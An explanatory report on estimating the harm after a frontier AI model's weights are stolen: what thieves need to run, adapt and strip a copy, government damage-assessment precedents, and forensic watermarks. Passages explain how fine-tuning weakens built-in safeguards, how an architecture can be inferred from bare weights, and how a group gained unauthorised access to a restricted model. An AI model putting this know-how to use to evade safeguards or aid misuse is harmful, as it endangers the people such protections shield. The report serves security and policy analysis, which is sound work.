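# Assessing the damage after a frontier AI model's weights are stolen

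## Stolen model weights and the questions a damage assessment asks

A damage assessment is an organised estimate, made by the victim or its government after a theft, of what the thief took and can do with it. Governments have made such estimates for decades after major espionage losses. Developers of frontier AI models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, could need to do the same if somebody steals a copy of a model. The developer can't cancel the copy as it could a stolen password, because the copy runs on any suitable machine, with no connection to the developer, for as long as the thief keeps it. The thief, meaning whoever holds the stolen copy, may be a state, a company or a criminal group. The developer has to estimate what this particular thief can do with the model, how soon, at what scale and for how long.

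### What the copy consists of

The thief holds a set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and can run the model with the right software. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes of storage, according to a 2024 report on securing model weights by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, a US policy research organisation. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Software splits the input text into tokens, each usually a word or part of one. RAND uses an average of about four tokens for every three words. The software passes the tokens through the weights to compute the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model to change its behaviour or add a skill. It works by altering the weights, so a thief who has them can fine-tune the model without anyone's permission.

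Many large models are mixtures of experts. Most of their weights are in blocks called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few blocks for each token. The active parameters are the weights used for any one token. In a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, 40 billion of them active, each token takes roughly 4 percent of the arithmetic that an undivided model of the same size would need. This makes a stolen model much cheaper to run, but the thief's machines still need enough memory for all trillion weights, because the next token may go to different experts.

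RAND judged that once an attacker has the weights, misusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible". It named only two prerequisites: computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure of layers and connections that the weights fit into. It put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words. (RAND's text mistakenly gives the second figure per word.) RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is much less information, an engineer can memorize it, and far more employees need to know it. A thief who failed to get the architecture might work it out from how the weights are arranged.

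Training costs help explain why a thief would target the weights. RAND cited reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing the weights would require that money, the training data and the developer's methods, while a thief would pay only for inference. At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

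Still, "eminently feasible" is a judgement that no experiment with a stolen model supports. It appears in the chapter explaining why the report covers weights and leaves out training data and source code. The price per token dates from 2024 and applies to machines that somebody has already bought, set up and kept busy, so a thief may be unable to match it. RAND's two prerequisites also leave out the people who know how to run a model of that size. The same chapter describes "planning for harm mitigation in case the model is exfiltrated" as important but outside the report's focus, which is preventing theft.

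### Safeguards that stay behind and safeguards that travel

Most leading developers keep their best models closed, which means the weights stay on servers the company controls or trusts and customers send in requests. This lets developers use served safeguards, which are protections that run on those servers alongside the model. They include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring and account bans. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic found that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported accounts. It could do so partly because the requests passed through a system it oversaw, but a stolen copy has neither that oversight nor the other served safeguards.

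A stolen copy of a model keeps the safeguards built into its weights until the thief removes them. For example, the developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, or kept dangerous material out of its training data so that the model lacks that knowledge.

The closest public evidence on how long safeguards last after a theft comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for organisations that run such models. The companies warn that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. They add that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. Justin Cappos, a professor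 of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model the safeguards are gone. This is true of safeguards the provider runs, but someone still has to remove the built-in ones, and an assessor needs to find out how much work that takes.

Evidence from open-weight models also needs adjusting before anyone applies it to a theft. People who download an open-weight model usually get documentation and working software with it, and they can get help from many other users who have already had the same problems. Someone who steals a closed model's weights may have none of these.

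### The chain of questions

An assessor can break the estimate into seven questions. Each presupposes some answer to those before it.

1. What did the thief take? The copy may be complete or partial, finished or half-trained, and it may or may not come with the architecture and the developer's own software.
2. Can the thief run it? That takes suitable machines and people with the skill to set them up.
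3. At what scale? A thief who can keep one copy of the model busy is in a different position from one who can run a hundred thousand.
4. Can the thief adapt it? This covers both removing the built-in safeguards and fine-tuning the model for the thief's own purpose.
5. What does it add? The added capability is whatever the thief can do with the stolen model beyond what it could do with the best alternative it already had, such as an open-weight model, a model of its own or a paid account with another company.
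6. When? The time to operational use runs from the theft to the first use of the model for the thief's own purpose.
7. For how long? The advantage fades as equally good models become available elsewhere, or as defenders repair the weaknesses that the model helps to exploit.

A failure at any link lowers the damage. In an example with invented numbers, a criminal group steals a model that is good at finding software flaws and wants to use it against 100 programs that hospitals run. The developer's tests suggest that the model would find a usable flaw in 60 of them. If the group's copy lacks a few files, it may not work at all, in which case the damage is close to zero. If the copy is complete but the group can rent only enough computing power to examine ten programs before the hospitals update their systems, it finds six flaws. A free open-weight model on the same machines would have found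 four, so the theft adds two. A state with the same files and a large data centre could examine all 100 programs and find 60 flaws. The free model would have found 40, so the theft adds 20.

In this example, the developer lost the same weights both times, but the damage differed by a factor of ten. An estimate based only on the model's test scores (60 out of 100) is therefore too high for both thieves and doesn't distinguish between them. The weak links can also change. A group short of computing power can rent more next month or sell the copy to someone who has plenty. Some apparent limits on the damage will therefore only delay it, and an assessor would have to revisit the answers as the thief's position changes.

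### The public record so far

No damage assessment for a stolen leading closed model appears to be public, and few such thefts are publicly known. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best, and of a second that arguably counts. It cites LLaMA, a Meta language model that leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Alexandra Alper reported for Reuters in autumn 2026 that few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights were known. Other thefts may be unknown to the public, because a company that discovers one has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a careful thief would leave no trace.

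Until that changes, estimates have to rely on indirect evidence from leaks of weaker models, experience with open-weight models, developers' safety tests, and older espionage cases involving other kinds of secrets.

The press also describes events as leaks or thefts when no weights left the developer. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, described how they got in. One member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past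 practices, which it had learned about from an earlier breach at the AI training startup Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group built simple websites with the model and carried out no attacks, and nothing indicated that the access reached beyond the vendor's environment or that Anthropic's own systems were compromised.

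This was unauthorised use of a hosted model, although the headline said "leaked". The group could send requests to Mythos, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it could copy the weights. The operator of a hosted model can shut an intruder out and, if it keeps logs, read the intruder's requests and the model's answers, which limits the damage. After weights are stolen, the developer has no account to close and no record of how the thief later uses them.

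Training a rival model on another model's outputs differs from stealing its weights, because the copyist gets a new model, not the original. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of drawing 16 million exchanges from Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

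The closest thing to a newer case came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American startup that provides infrastructure for running AI models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg story, says that intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customers' accounts and in some cases reached datasets and partially created models. In a second attack, on 24 October, hackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts the startup's servers and accessed tens of thousands of files. The account does not establish that anyone copied weights, so an assessor could not get past the first question in the chain. It also names no leading developer's model among the losses.

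Members of Congress have begun to ask for better information. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's report for Reuters, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access model weights illegally, and for details of the companies' defences. Khanna argued that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click. Whether copying the weights would erase that lead depends on how much computing power China could devote to the stolen model and how far its own models already lag. Khanna's requests, as reported, did not cover either factor. None of the five companies appears to have published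 a reply by late November.

Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks had sent a similar letter in April to nine companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, with nine questions to answer by 20 May, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They compared stealing weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint, in a passage that 盧 translated for Taiwan's Liberty Times in *中共間諜多招竊取AI技術 美國會促9大AI企業交代防北京滲透措施* (2026). The comparison is fair as to the cost of training, but it leaves out the machines and skill needed to use the weights. One of the senators' questions was whether each company has a policy of notifying the US government when it detects a security threat, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). If a company kept a theft to itself, the government could begin its own damage assessment only after learning of the loss from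 another source.

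## How governments assess espionage damage, and who would assess stolen weights

The United States has written procedures for assessing the loss of classified intelligence and the theft of sensitive military data from defence contractors. Both kinds of loss resemble a theft of weights, but a commercial AI model would usually fall outside both procedures. Officials assessing its theft would probably still start from them, and past assessments show where the work tends to go wrong.

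### Classified intelligence

Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, governs how the United States assesses damage to classified intelligence. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The directive dates from 27 June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*, and was still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026.

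Agencies must conduct an assessment when an actual or suspected disclosure of classified national intelligence may damage national security. If the material came from a single agency and the loss affects no one else, the head of that agency conducts the assessment after confirming both points with the National Counterintelligence Executive. If several agencies are affected, they assess the loss together, and the Director of National Intelligence may put the Counterintelligence Executive in charge. The affected parties check the draft for factual errors and receive copies of the final version. Agency heads must then carry out the measures it recommends for limiting the damage.

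Directive 732 distinguishes a damage assessment from an equity review, which establishes only what the agency may have lost, who originated it and which programs the loss may affect. An equity review includes no analysis or recommendations. A developer could do the equivalent for stolen weights mostly on its own, by listing the models and software on the servers that the intruder reached.

A full assessment has ten required parts. Several match questions that an assessor of stolen weights would ask: what material the agency lost, how much and over what period, how long the affected systems will stay in service, and how likely the material is to reach other hostile parties. The assessment must also estimate the actual or potential damage to national security, and cover how the loss happened, the security weaknesses behind it and any foreign involvement.

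None of the ten expressly covers the adversary's means of exploiting the material, such as its machines, money or staff. For much classified intelligence, this omission hardly matters. A government that learns a spy's name can arrest him without special equipment. But a thief with a terabyte of weights can't use them without suitable machines. Assessors can go further than the directive requires, and in 1999 US intelligence did estimate what China had gained from American nuclear secrets. An assessment of stolen weights would have to focus on the thief's means.

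A more basic obstacle is that the directive covers only classified national intelligence. A commercial model's weights are not in that category, although a version that an agency had fine-tuned on classified reports might be.

### Data stolen from defence contractors

The Defense Department's procedure deals with losses at private companies, so it is a closer model for an AI developer. It is based on a standard contract clause, 252.204-7012, in the department's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The clause covers unclassified but controlled information that a contractor receives or produces for a defence contract. A 2026 reorganisation of the department's cybersecurity clauses left this one in place, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

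A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must report it within 72 hours. It must also search for evidence of what the intruder compromised, including which computers, data and user accounts. It has to keep images of the affected systems and the relevant network traffic records for at least 90 days after the report, during which the department can request the evidence or decline it. If the department decides to assess the damage, the contractor hands the evidence over. For stolen weights, the traffic records would be especially valuable because they could show whether enough data left the network to make up a complete model.

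The Department of Defense's *Guidance to Stakeholders for Implementing Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement Clause 252.204-7012* (2015) describes what happens next, under an earlier version of the clause. The department's Cyber Crime Center receives the report and passes it to the official who manages the contract. Each military department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense has a Damage Assessment Management Office, which then decides, together with the program that owns the data, whether to request the evidence. If they don't need it, they close the case. If they do, the office brings in people who know the technology, who may include systems engineers, scientists, intelligence staff and military operators. The office writes a suitably classified report and an unclassified summary.

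The summary goes into the contract file, and the contracting officer tells the contractor that the process is complete. The guidance has no step for sharing the findings with the contractor. An AI developer in the same position could hand over its logs and then have to decide how to protect its customers without ever learning what the government had concluded about the thief.

More recent practice looks similar. The DoD Cyber Crime Center notifies the damage assessment office by email and makes incident reports available to government users within two hours of receipt, according to its *DoD–Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment*. The center also warns contractors that giving forensic images to the Justice Department does not fulfil their duty to the Defense Department. However, GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the Defense Department had not fully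 implemented its processes for managing cyber incidents and lacked complete data on the incidents its staff reported.

Even if an AI developer has a defence contract, this procedure covers only information that is tied to the contract and subject to government controls on its handling. It probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose model that the developer sells to everyone, but it might cover a version built for a military customer. Before any assessment begins, the contracting officer must check that the contract contains the clause. If it doesn't, an assessment may amount to a change to the contract, according to Department of Defense procedures. The two sides would presumably have to negotiate that change while the evidence aged.

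### Snowden and the assumption that everything was lost

Both procedures begin with establishing what the victim lost, which is often hard. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave classified documents to journalists in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) puts the number he removed at more than 1.5 million. The public version is redacted and often cites classified documents, so readers can't check many of its judgements, and it is openly hostile to Snowden. Its account of how the government assessed the loss is more useful, because there the committee also criticises the intelligence agencies.

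Investigators of a case like this may arrive at four different counts: the files the person could open, those he copied inside the network, those he carried out, and those that reached an adversary. Snowden ran automated download tools over lists of internal web addresses and searched his colleagues' network drives. He first saved what he found on his own network drive, which was inside the NSA's systems. A log of those downloads would show that he had access to the files and copied them, but investigators would need further evidence to prove that a file left the building, and still more to prove that a foreign government has it.

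The committee says Snowden "removed" all 1.5 million documents, but in a partly redacted passage it concedes that it is not clear which of them other parties had. By August 2016 the press had published or referenced fewer than 1,500 of them, less than a tenth of one percent. Snowden insisted that he had not shared the full set with anyone. In response, the committee cited a senior Russian parliamentarian's remark that Snowden had shared intelligence with the Russian government, though the remark does not specify how much.

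The government responded with two assessments that used different methods. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents to find the greatest damage that could have resulted. The intelligence agencies sorted the documents into three tiers, with those the media had disclosed in the top tier, and assessed only a small subset. The committee was concerned that the agencies had no plans to assess the vast majority of the documents. It also noted that the agencies' assessment contained no judgement on whether Snowden was a foreign agent and no recommendations for better security. Directive 732 calls for an account of any foreign involvement and, when appropriate, for recommendations.

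The Defense Department's approach assumes that everything is lost, so it gives an upper limit on the damage. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the department's review had identified 13 high-risk issues by June 2016, eight of them involving military capabilities. American troops would be at greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information, but the review of the documents could not establish whether either did. The assumption is also expensive to act on, because replacing a compromised system costs the same whether or not the adversary ever read about it. The committee said the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on mitigation and would eventually spend billions.

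Still, an army that keeps relying on a system the enemy understands may lose lives, and this can justify paying for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The intelligence agencies' method saved effort, but if an adversary did obtain the unassessed documents, nobody had worked out what those documents revealed.

For stolen weights, the equivalent of the Defense Department's assumption is that the thief has a complete working copy of every model on every server it reached. An assessor could start with that assumption and relax it as evidence came in, for instance if traffic records showed that the amount of data that left was much smaller than the largest model.

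### Vault 7 and the missing logs

The CIA had much less information to work with when it assessed the loss of its hacking tools. WikiLeaks began publishing material about them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force reported on the loss that October. An excerpt of its report became public after the Justice Department used it in court filings and then gave it to the office of Senator Ron Wyden.

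According to the excerpt that Wyden released, the task force assessed that a CIA employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016, which it compared to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text. The upper figure is about 190 times the lower one. The task force said it could not determine the precise scope because the software development network that held the data did not require user activity to be monitored. It was more certain that WikiLeaks had published fuller descriptions of 35 tools, as well as user guides and a limited amount of source code from two parts of the network.

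In his covering letter, Wyden quoted only the lower figure, which was already enough to make this the largest data loss in the CIA's history. A minimum is safe to quote in public, but it is little help to someone who has to estimate the harm.

TechTarget reported that the CIA did not realise it had lost anything until WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after the theft. The task force added that the agency might still have been unaware if the thief had worked for a hostile state and published nothing. ASIS International's *Report Says CIA Was More Focused on Cyber Offense* also includes this passage. A damage assessment that starts a year late has to allow for the possibility that the thief may have used the material during that year.

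An AI developer with equally poor records would be worse off. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The lower Vault 7 figure would be 9 percent of that model, and the upper figure would be enough for 17 copies. An assessor with that range could not tell whether the thief had a fragment or the whole model, and a heavily compressed copy might fit within even the lower figure. Stealing half of a collection of separate tools does perhaps half the damage, but half a model may be nearly useless, so uncertainty about how much was taken can leave the assessor unable to tell whether there was almost no damage or the full amount.

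### Dividing the work between developer and government

Neither procedure assigns anyone to assess the theft of a commercial model, but several bodies could take part. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity, named some of them in testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). To help prevent theft, he proposed that AI developers share information about threats with the intelligence agencies through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and through two NSA centres that deal with AI security and with industry. He described CISA as short of staff after layoffs. The developer and the government could use the same channels to share information for a damage assessment, since each holds part of the answer to every question in the chain.

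| Question | What the developer can supply | What the government can supply |
|---|---|---|
| What did the thief take? | Access logs, traffic records, a list of models and software on the affected servers | Sightings of the copy elsewhere |
| Can the thief run it, and at what scale? | The memory and machines that the model needs | Estimates of the thief's chips and engineers |
| Can the thief adapt it? | Its own fine-tuning and safeguard tests | The thief's record with other models |
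| What does it add? | Test results, including unpublished ones | The models and tools the thief already had |
| When, and for how long? | How long its own staff needed to put the model into service, and when a successor is due | The thief's plans and the state of likely targets' defences |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer knows each running copy of the model uses 16 chips, and the government believes the thief can spare 8,000. Together they can estimate that the thief could run 500 copies, which neither could have worked out alone. If the government's chip estimate could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the range is 125 to 2,000 copies, and the developer's knowledge of its own model can't narrow it.

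The government's half of the table can be unreliable. Lohn told the commission that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips, so official export figures will miss some of the machines a Chinese thief could use. He also warned against assuming that Chinese developers want what American ones want. In his account, American companies compete to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese companies try to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. A thief with the Chinese aim might use the stolen model to improve its own cheaper ones and never run it for customers. An assessor who counted only running copies would then miss most of the effect.

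The developer may have lost more than the model. Lohn said that AI companies hold backlogs of thousands of newly discovered, unfixed software vulnerabilities. A thief who copied such a list along with the weights could start attacking before getting the model running. Only the developer would know that the list was on the same network.

Each side also has reasons to slant its part of the assessment. A developer that reports a serious theft may lose customers and investors. If it is a defence contractor, then under the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* rules, the contracting officer will consider the incident when judging overall whether the company has met its security obligations. The easiest way for a developer to understate a loss is to announce that it has no evidence the weights left its systems. That can be true simply because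 the company kept no logs, as the CIA's experience shows.

The same developer might overstate the damage if it wanted government protection or restrictions on foreign rivals, and claiming that its stolen model is extraordinarily dangerous also advertises the model. Officials also have mixed motives. An agency that had helped protect the model would prefer the theft to look minor, while one seeking a larger budget or tighter export controls would prefer it to look serious.

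These motives don't mean that either side would distort the estimate. The CIA's task force called its own agency's security procedures "woefully lax", and it reported the embarrassing upper figure of 34 terabytes alongside the lower one. But it was writing for the CIA's director and didn't expect the public to see the report, which is an argument for the Defense Department's practice of writing a frank classified report and a separate summary. Government analysts, unlike a company's staff, also have to follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, a directive on how to produce and evaluate intelligence analysis.

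The Defense Department's clause requires the department to protect a contractor's proprietary information and to release only as much of it as the purpose requires. The department may still pass such information to counterintelligence investigators and to organisations whose missions the loss affects. A developer worried about its trade secrets might share unpublished test results on similar terms, but it could refuse if no contract or law required it to share them.

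### Worst case or most likely case

The two sides would also need to agree on what kind of estimate they were making. A worst-case estimate makes the least favourable assumption at every step: the copy is complete, the thief has plenty of chips, its engineers are excellent, and so on. Each assumption may be plausible, but the combination can be very unlikely. If five assumptions each have a one-in-five chance of being true, and the chances are independent, all five will be true in one case out of 3,125. In practice they are not independent. A state with a large stock of chips probably has good engineers too, so the combined chance is higher, perhaps much higher. The assessor therefore needs to know what kind of thief is involved before estimating the combined chance.

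A most-likely estimate can instead understate the harm. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the thief's copy is incomplete and useless, and a 20 percent chance that it is complete and would let the thief find 20 extra flaws in hospital software. The most likely number of extra flaws is zero, the worst case is 20, and the probability-weighted average is four. A minister who heard only the most likely number would do nothing, and one who heard only the worst case might spend five times what the average harm justified.

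Which damage estimate to use depends on the decision. Hospitals that can easily install pending updates should assume the worst case and install them, since little is lost if the thief turns out to have nothing. Deciding whether to replace a military system or retaliate against a foreign government also requires estimating how likely the damage is. After the Snowden leak, the Defense Department estimated the maximum damage from all the documents and the intelligence agencies examined a few more closely, but neither assessment alone gave the likely damage from the whole loss.

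### Duties to report a theft

All of this assumes that the government learns of the theft. Lohn told the commission that few bills, and fewer laws, impose cybersecurity duties on AI developers. He named two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and said they make "generic demands for incident reporting and abstract cyber defenses". He did not describe any duty to estimate what a thief could do with a stolen model.

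Lohn wants more specific federal rules. He argues that large developers can afford to comply, and notes that SB 53 already picks out companies by their computing budgets and by annual revenue of at least $500 million. He suggests that if Congress doesn't act, the government could copy its approach to pipelines and railways, where the Transportation Security Administration issued cybersecurity directives and upheld them under both the Biden and Trump administrations. CISA has a comparable role for information technology, and Lohn thinks it may be able to order AI developers to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches.

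The Defense Department's clause is more useful for assessing damage than a simple duty to report a theft, because it also requires the contractor to preserve the evidence and hand it over on request. Even that would not have been enough for the Vault 7 assessment, because the CIA's network had never recorded the relevant activity. A rule meant to support damage assessment would therefore need to cover what developers log before any theft, especially who reads the weights and how much data leaves the servers that hold them.

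### Evidence that would revise the estimate

An assessment in the first weeks after a theft would rest mostly on inference. Later evidence about what the thief was doing with the model could change it considerably.

If investigators obtain a suspect copy of the weights, a forensic watermark, which is a message hidden in the weights, can show whether the copy is the stolen model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests a watermark whose 128-bit message records the time and place of storage, such as a particular data centre or server. The method adds error-correcting bits to the message and spreads the result over randomly chosen weights in a layer, changing each one slightly.

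Each change is hard to notice alone, but someone who knows the pattern can easily detect the changes together by adding them up. If the layer's weights have a standard deviation of σ and the pattern covers R of them, each change has a size of 6σ/√R, which is 6 percent of σ for 10,000 weights. The R changes add up to 6σ√R. Random variation among the weights contributes only about σ√R to the same sum, provided the weights vary independently, so in this idealised case the signal is six times the noise.

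Brown and colleagues put the watermark in one layer of a small model and fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong afterward, and error correction recovered the entire message. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip. They did not test deliberate removal, which a competent thief would try. The fine-tuning was also light. Elsewhere in the paper, they trained a heavily compressed model on a billion tokens, about 800 times as many, to restore its performance, but they did not test whether the watermark survives that treatment.

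An assessor who recovers the watermark's message would learn which copy the thief took and roughly when, which helps establish what was on the server and how long the thief has had the model. But reading the message requires the weights, and a thief who keeps the model on its own machines never exposes them. A watermark is therefore most useful if somebody sells, leaks or seizes the copy.

When a suspect model is available only as an online service, investigators have to rely on behavioural fingerprints, which are patterns in a model's answers that distinguish it from other models. The developer can send the service a few hundred unusual prompts and compare the answers with those of its own model and several unrelated ones. A match is weaker evidence than a watermark, because a rival's model trained on the original's outputs may show the same patterns even if the rival never had the weights.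 A thief can also obscure the patterns by fine-tuning the copy.

A match is weaker evidence of theft when such imitation is common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators think there is a 10 percent chance that a service is running the stolen model, and that a stolen copy would match 90 percent of the time and an unrelated model 5 percent. A match then raises the chance to 67 percent. If imitation were common enough that 30 percent of services without the stolen weights also matched, a match would raise the chance only to 25 percent.

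Once investigators are fairly sure that a service is running the stolen model, assessors can use its speed, prices and number of users to estimate, rather than guess, roughly how much computing power the thief has devoted to the model.

If the thief uses the model secretly, investigators have no weights to inspect and no service to query, and such uses may be the most harmful. Evidence would then have to come from intelligence on the thief, such as which data centres it has reassigned, which specialists it has hired and what its officials say to one another. Attacks can also provide clues. If hackers start to exploit flaws that previously only the developer's model had found, the thief may be running the model or may have copied the developer's list of flaws. To check, the developer can look for exploited flaws that were not on its list at the time of the theft. If its model finds them easily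 when asked to look, and no other available model finds them as easily, that would suggest the thief is using the model.

A lack of evidence that the thief has used the model should lower the estimated probability of use only to the extent that the government could have detected it. Suppose an assessor initially puts that probability at 60 percent. If intelligence agencies had a 50 percent chance of detecting use within six months, six months without a detection would lower the estimate to 43 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance, it would fall to 57 percent.

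## What was taken, and the skill needed to make it run

The weights are the most valuable item a thief can take, but a developer runs its model with several other files and programs, most of them much smaller. A thief who missed some of these has to find substitutes or recreate them.

### The inventory

| Item | If the thief has it | If the thief lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | It can run the finished model | It has nothing to run, except perhaps the base model |
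| Base model (the weights before the developer trained them to follow instructions and refuse requests) | It has a version with no refusals to remove, but a less useful one | It has to deal with the safeguards built into the final weights |
| Architecture description | It can set up software to run the weights | It has to infer the architecture |
| Tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbered tokens and back) | The model can read and write text | The model's output is a stream of unexplained numbers |
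| Inference code | On the same kind of chip, the copy should run about as well as the developer's | It has to adapt public software, which may be slower and introduce errors |
| Agent software (which lets the model run commands and use tools) | The model works with the tools the developer tuned it for | It can use public alternatives |
| Training code and research notes | It can adapt this model more easily and build better ones | It has one model, which will become outdated |

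A base model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, in recent models, to reason through problems. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts this later training among the techniques that can greatly improve a model at low cost. A thief who took only the base model would have to do that training.

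A missing tokenizer is less serious than it looks in the table, because the tokenizer is a small file that developers usually keep with the weights, and some developers publish theirs. The weights include a row of numbers for each token, so a thief without the tokenizer would know how many tokens there are but not which piece of text each stands for. Reading the tokens would be like reading a cipher with perhaps 200,000 symbols.

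A developer can confine its weights to a few servers, but its research knowledge is spread across code on laptops, documents, chat channels and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably protect its weights more heavily than its research. If a thief got through the stronger protection, an assessor should seriously consider whether the thief also got through the weaker one, even if nobody saw it happen.

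### What the weights reveal about training

The weights are the end result of training and don't record which data the developer used, how it filtered them, what settings it chose or which experiments failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such knowledge algorithmic insights, a term that includes techniques for the main training run, later training and running the finished model. In their view, stolen weights give the thief a capability to use immediately, while stolen insights give the thief the means to build frontier models.

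The research behind a model can cost far more than its final training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The difference suggests how much of the work behind a model is missing from its weights, but it doesn't measure the cost of the missing knowledge, because the hardware also served other projects.

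A thief with only the weights also falls behind as methods improve. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to the same report. If the trend continued, the computing needed would halve three times in two years, so a developer with current methods could match a two-year-old stolen model using an eighth of the computing that the original needed.

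Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two qualifications. Weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, such as an unusual kind of layer. And a thief can only use stolen research with enough computing power, data and engineers, but a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them.

Much of what engineers know has been hard to steal because nobody wrote it down. Lohn gave the commission the example of advanced chipmaking machines, which take decades of experience to keep running even with stolen designs. He also warned that companies are now putting such experience into digital form so that AI agents can use it. An AI developer should therefore include in its inventory the instructions and records it keeps for its own agents, which may be a better guide to running the model than any manual.

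### Reading a bare weight file

A thief who has only the weights has a file of many tables of numbers, called tensors. Each tensor has a shape and usually a name, which often indicates what it does. Even without names, the shapes give clues to the model's structure. For example, a table with 200,000 rows and 8,192 columns would probably have one row for each token, which would give the size of the vocabulary and the width of the model. A group of tables that repeats 60 times would suggest 60 layers, and 128 identically shaped blocks within each layer would probably be experts.

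Some steps in the computation have no weights, so the file may contain no trace of them. Each layer applies a fixed formula called an activation function, and the routing component follows a rule for how many experts to use per token. Attention, the part of a layer that draws on earlier tokens, is split into parallel units called heads. A table 8,192 numbers wide has the same shape whether it serves 64 heads of 128 numbers or 128 heads of 64. Google's open-weight model Gemma multiplies each token's numbers by the square root of the model's width and adds 1 to certain weights before using them. These steps are in Gemma's code, and someone with only the tables would have to guess them.

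RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture this way but did not estimate the effort required. A respondent in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* guessed that it would take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. The high end is hard to believe, because no developer has spent close to a million person-years inventing an architecture. The low end is more plausible for a model with a fairly standard design.

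A thief who doesn't know some of the model's settings can guess them and check each guess by seeing how well the model predicts ordinary text. Ten unknown settings with two options each have 1,024 combinations, but if each correct choice improves the predictions a little, the thief can settle them one at a time. A new kind of layer would be much harder to work out, because the right answer would not be among the options.

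Two respondents in the forum also doubted that the problem would arise, arguing that a thief who can take the weights can very likely take at least part of the code. They offered no evidence, but the argument is strong for a server that runs the model, which must hold working inference software, and weaker for a storage server that holds only backups. An assessor therefore needs to know what kind of server the thief reached as well as which files were on it.

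### Compressed copies

A thief may have a compressed copy of the model, which stores each weight less precisely. Brown and colleagues measured how much worse such a copy performs after some retraining. They compressed two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

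| Model and retraining | Bits per weight | MMLU score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
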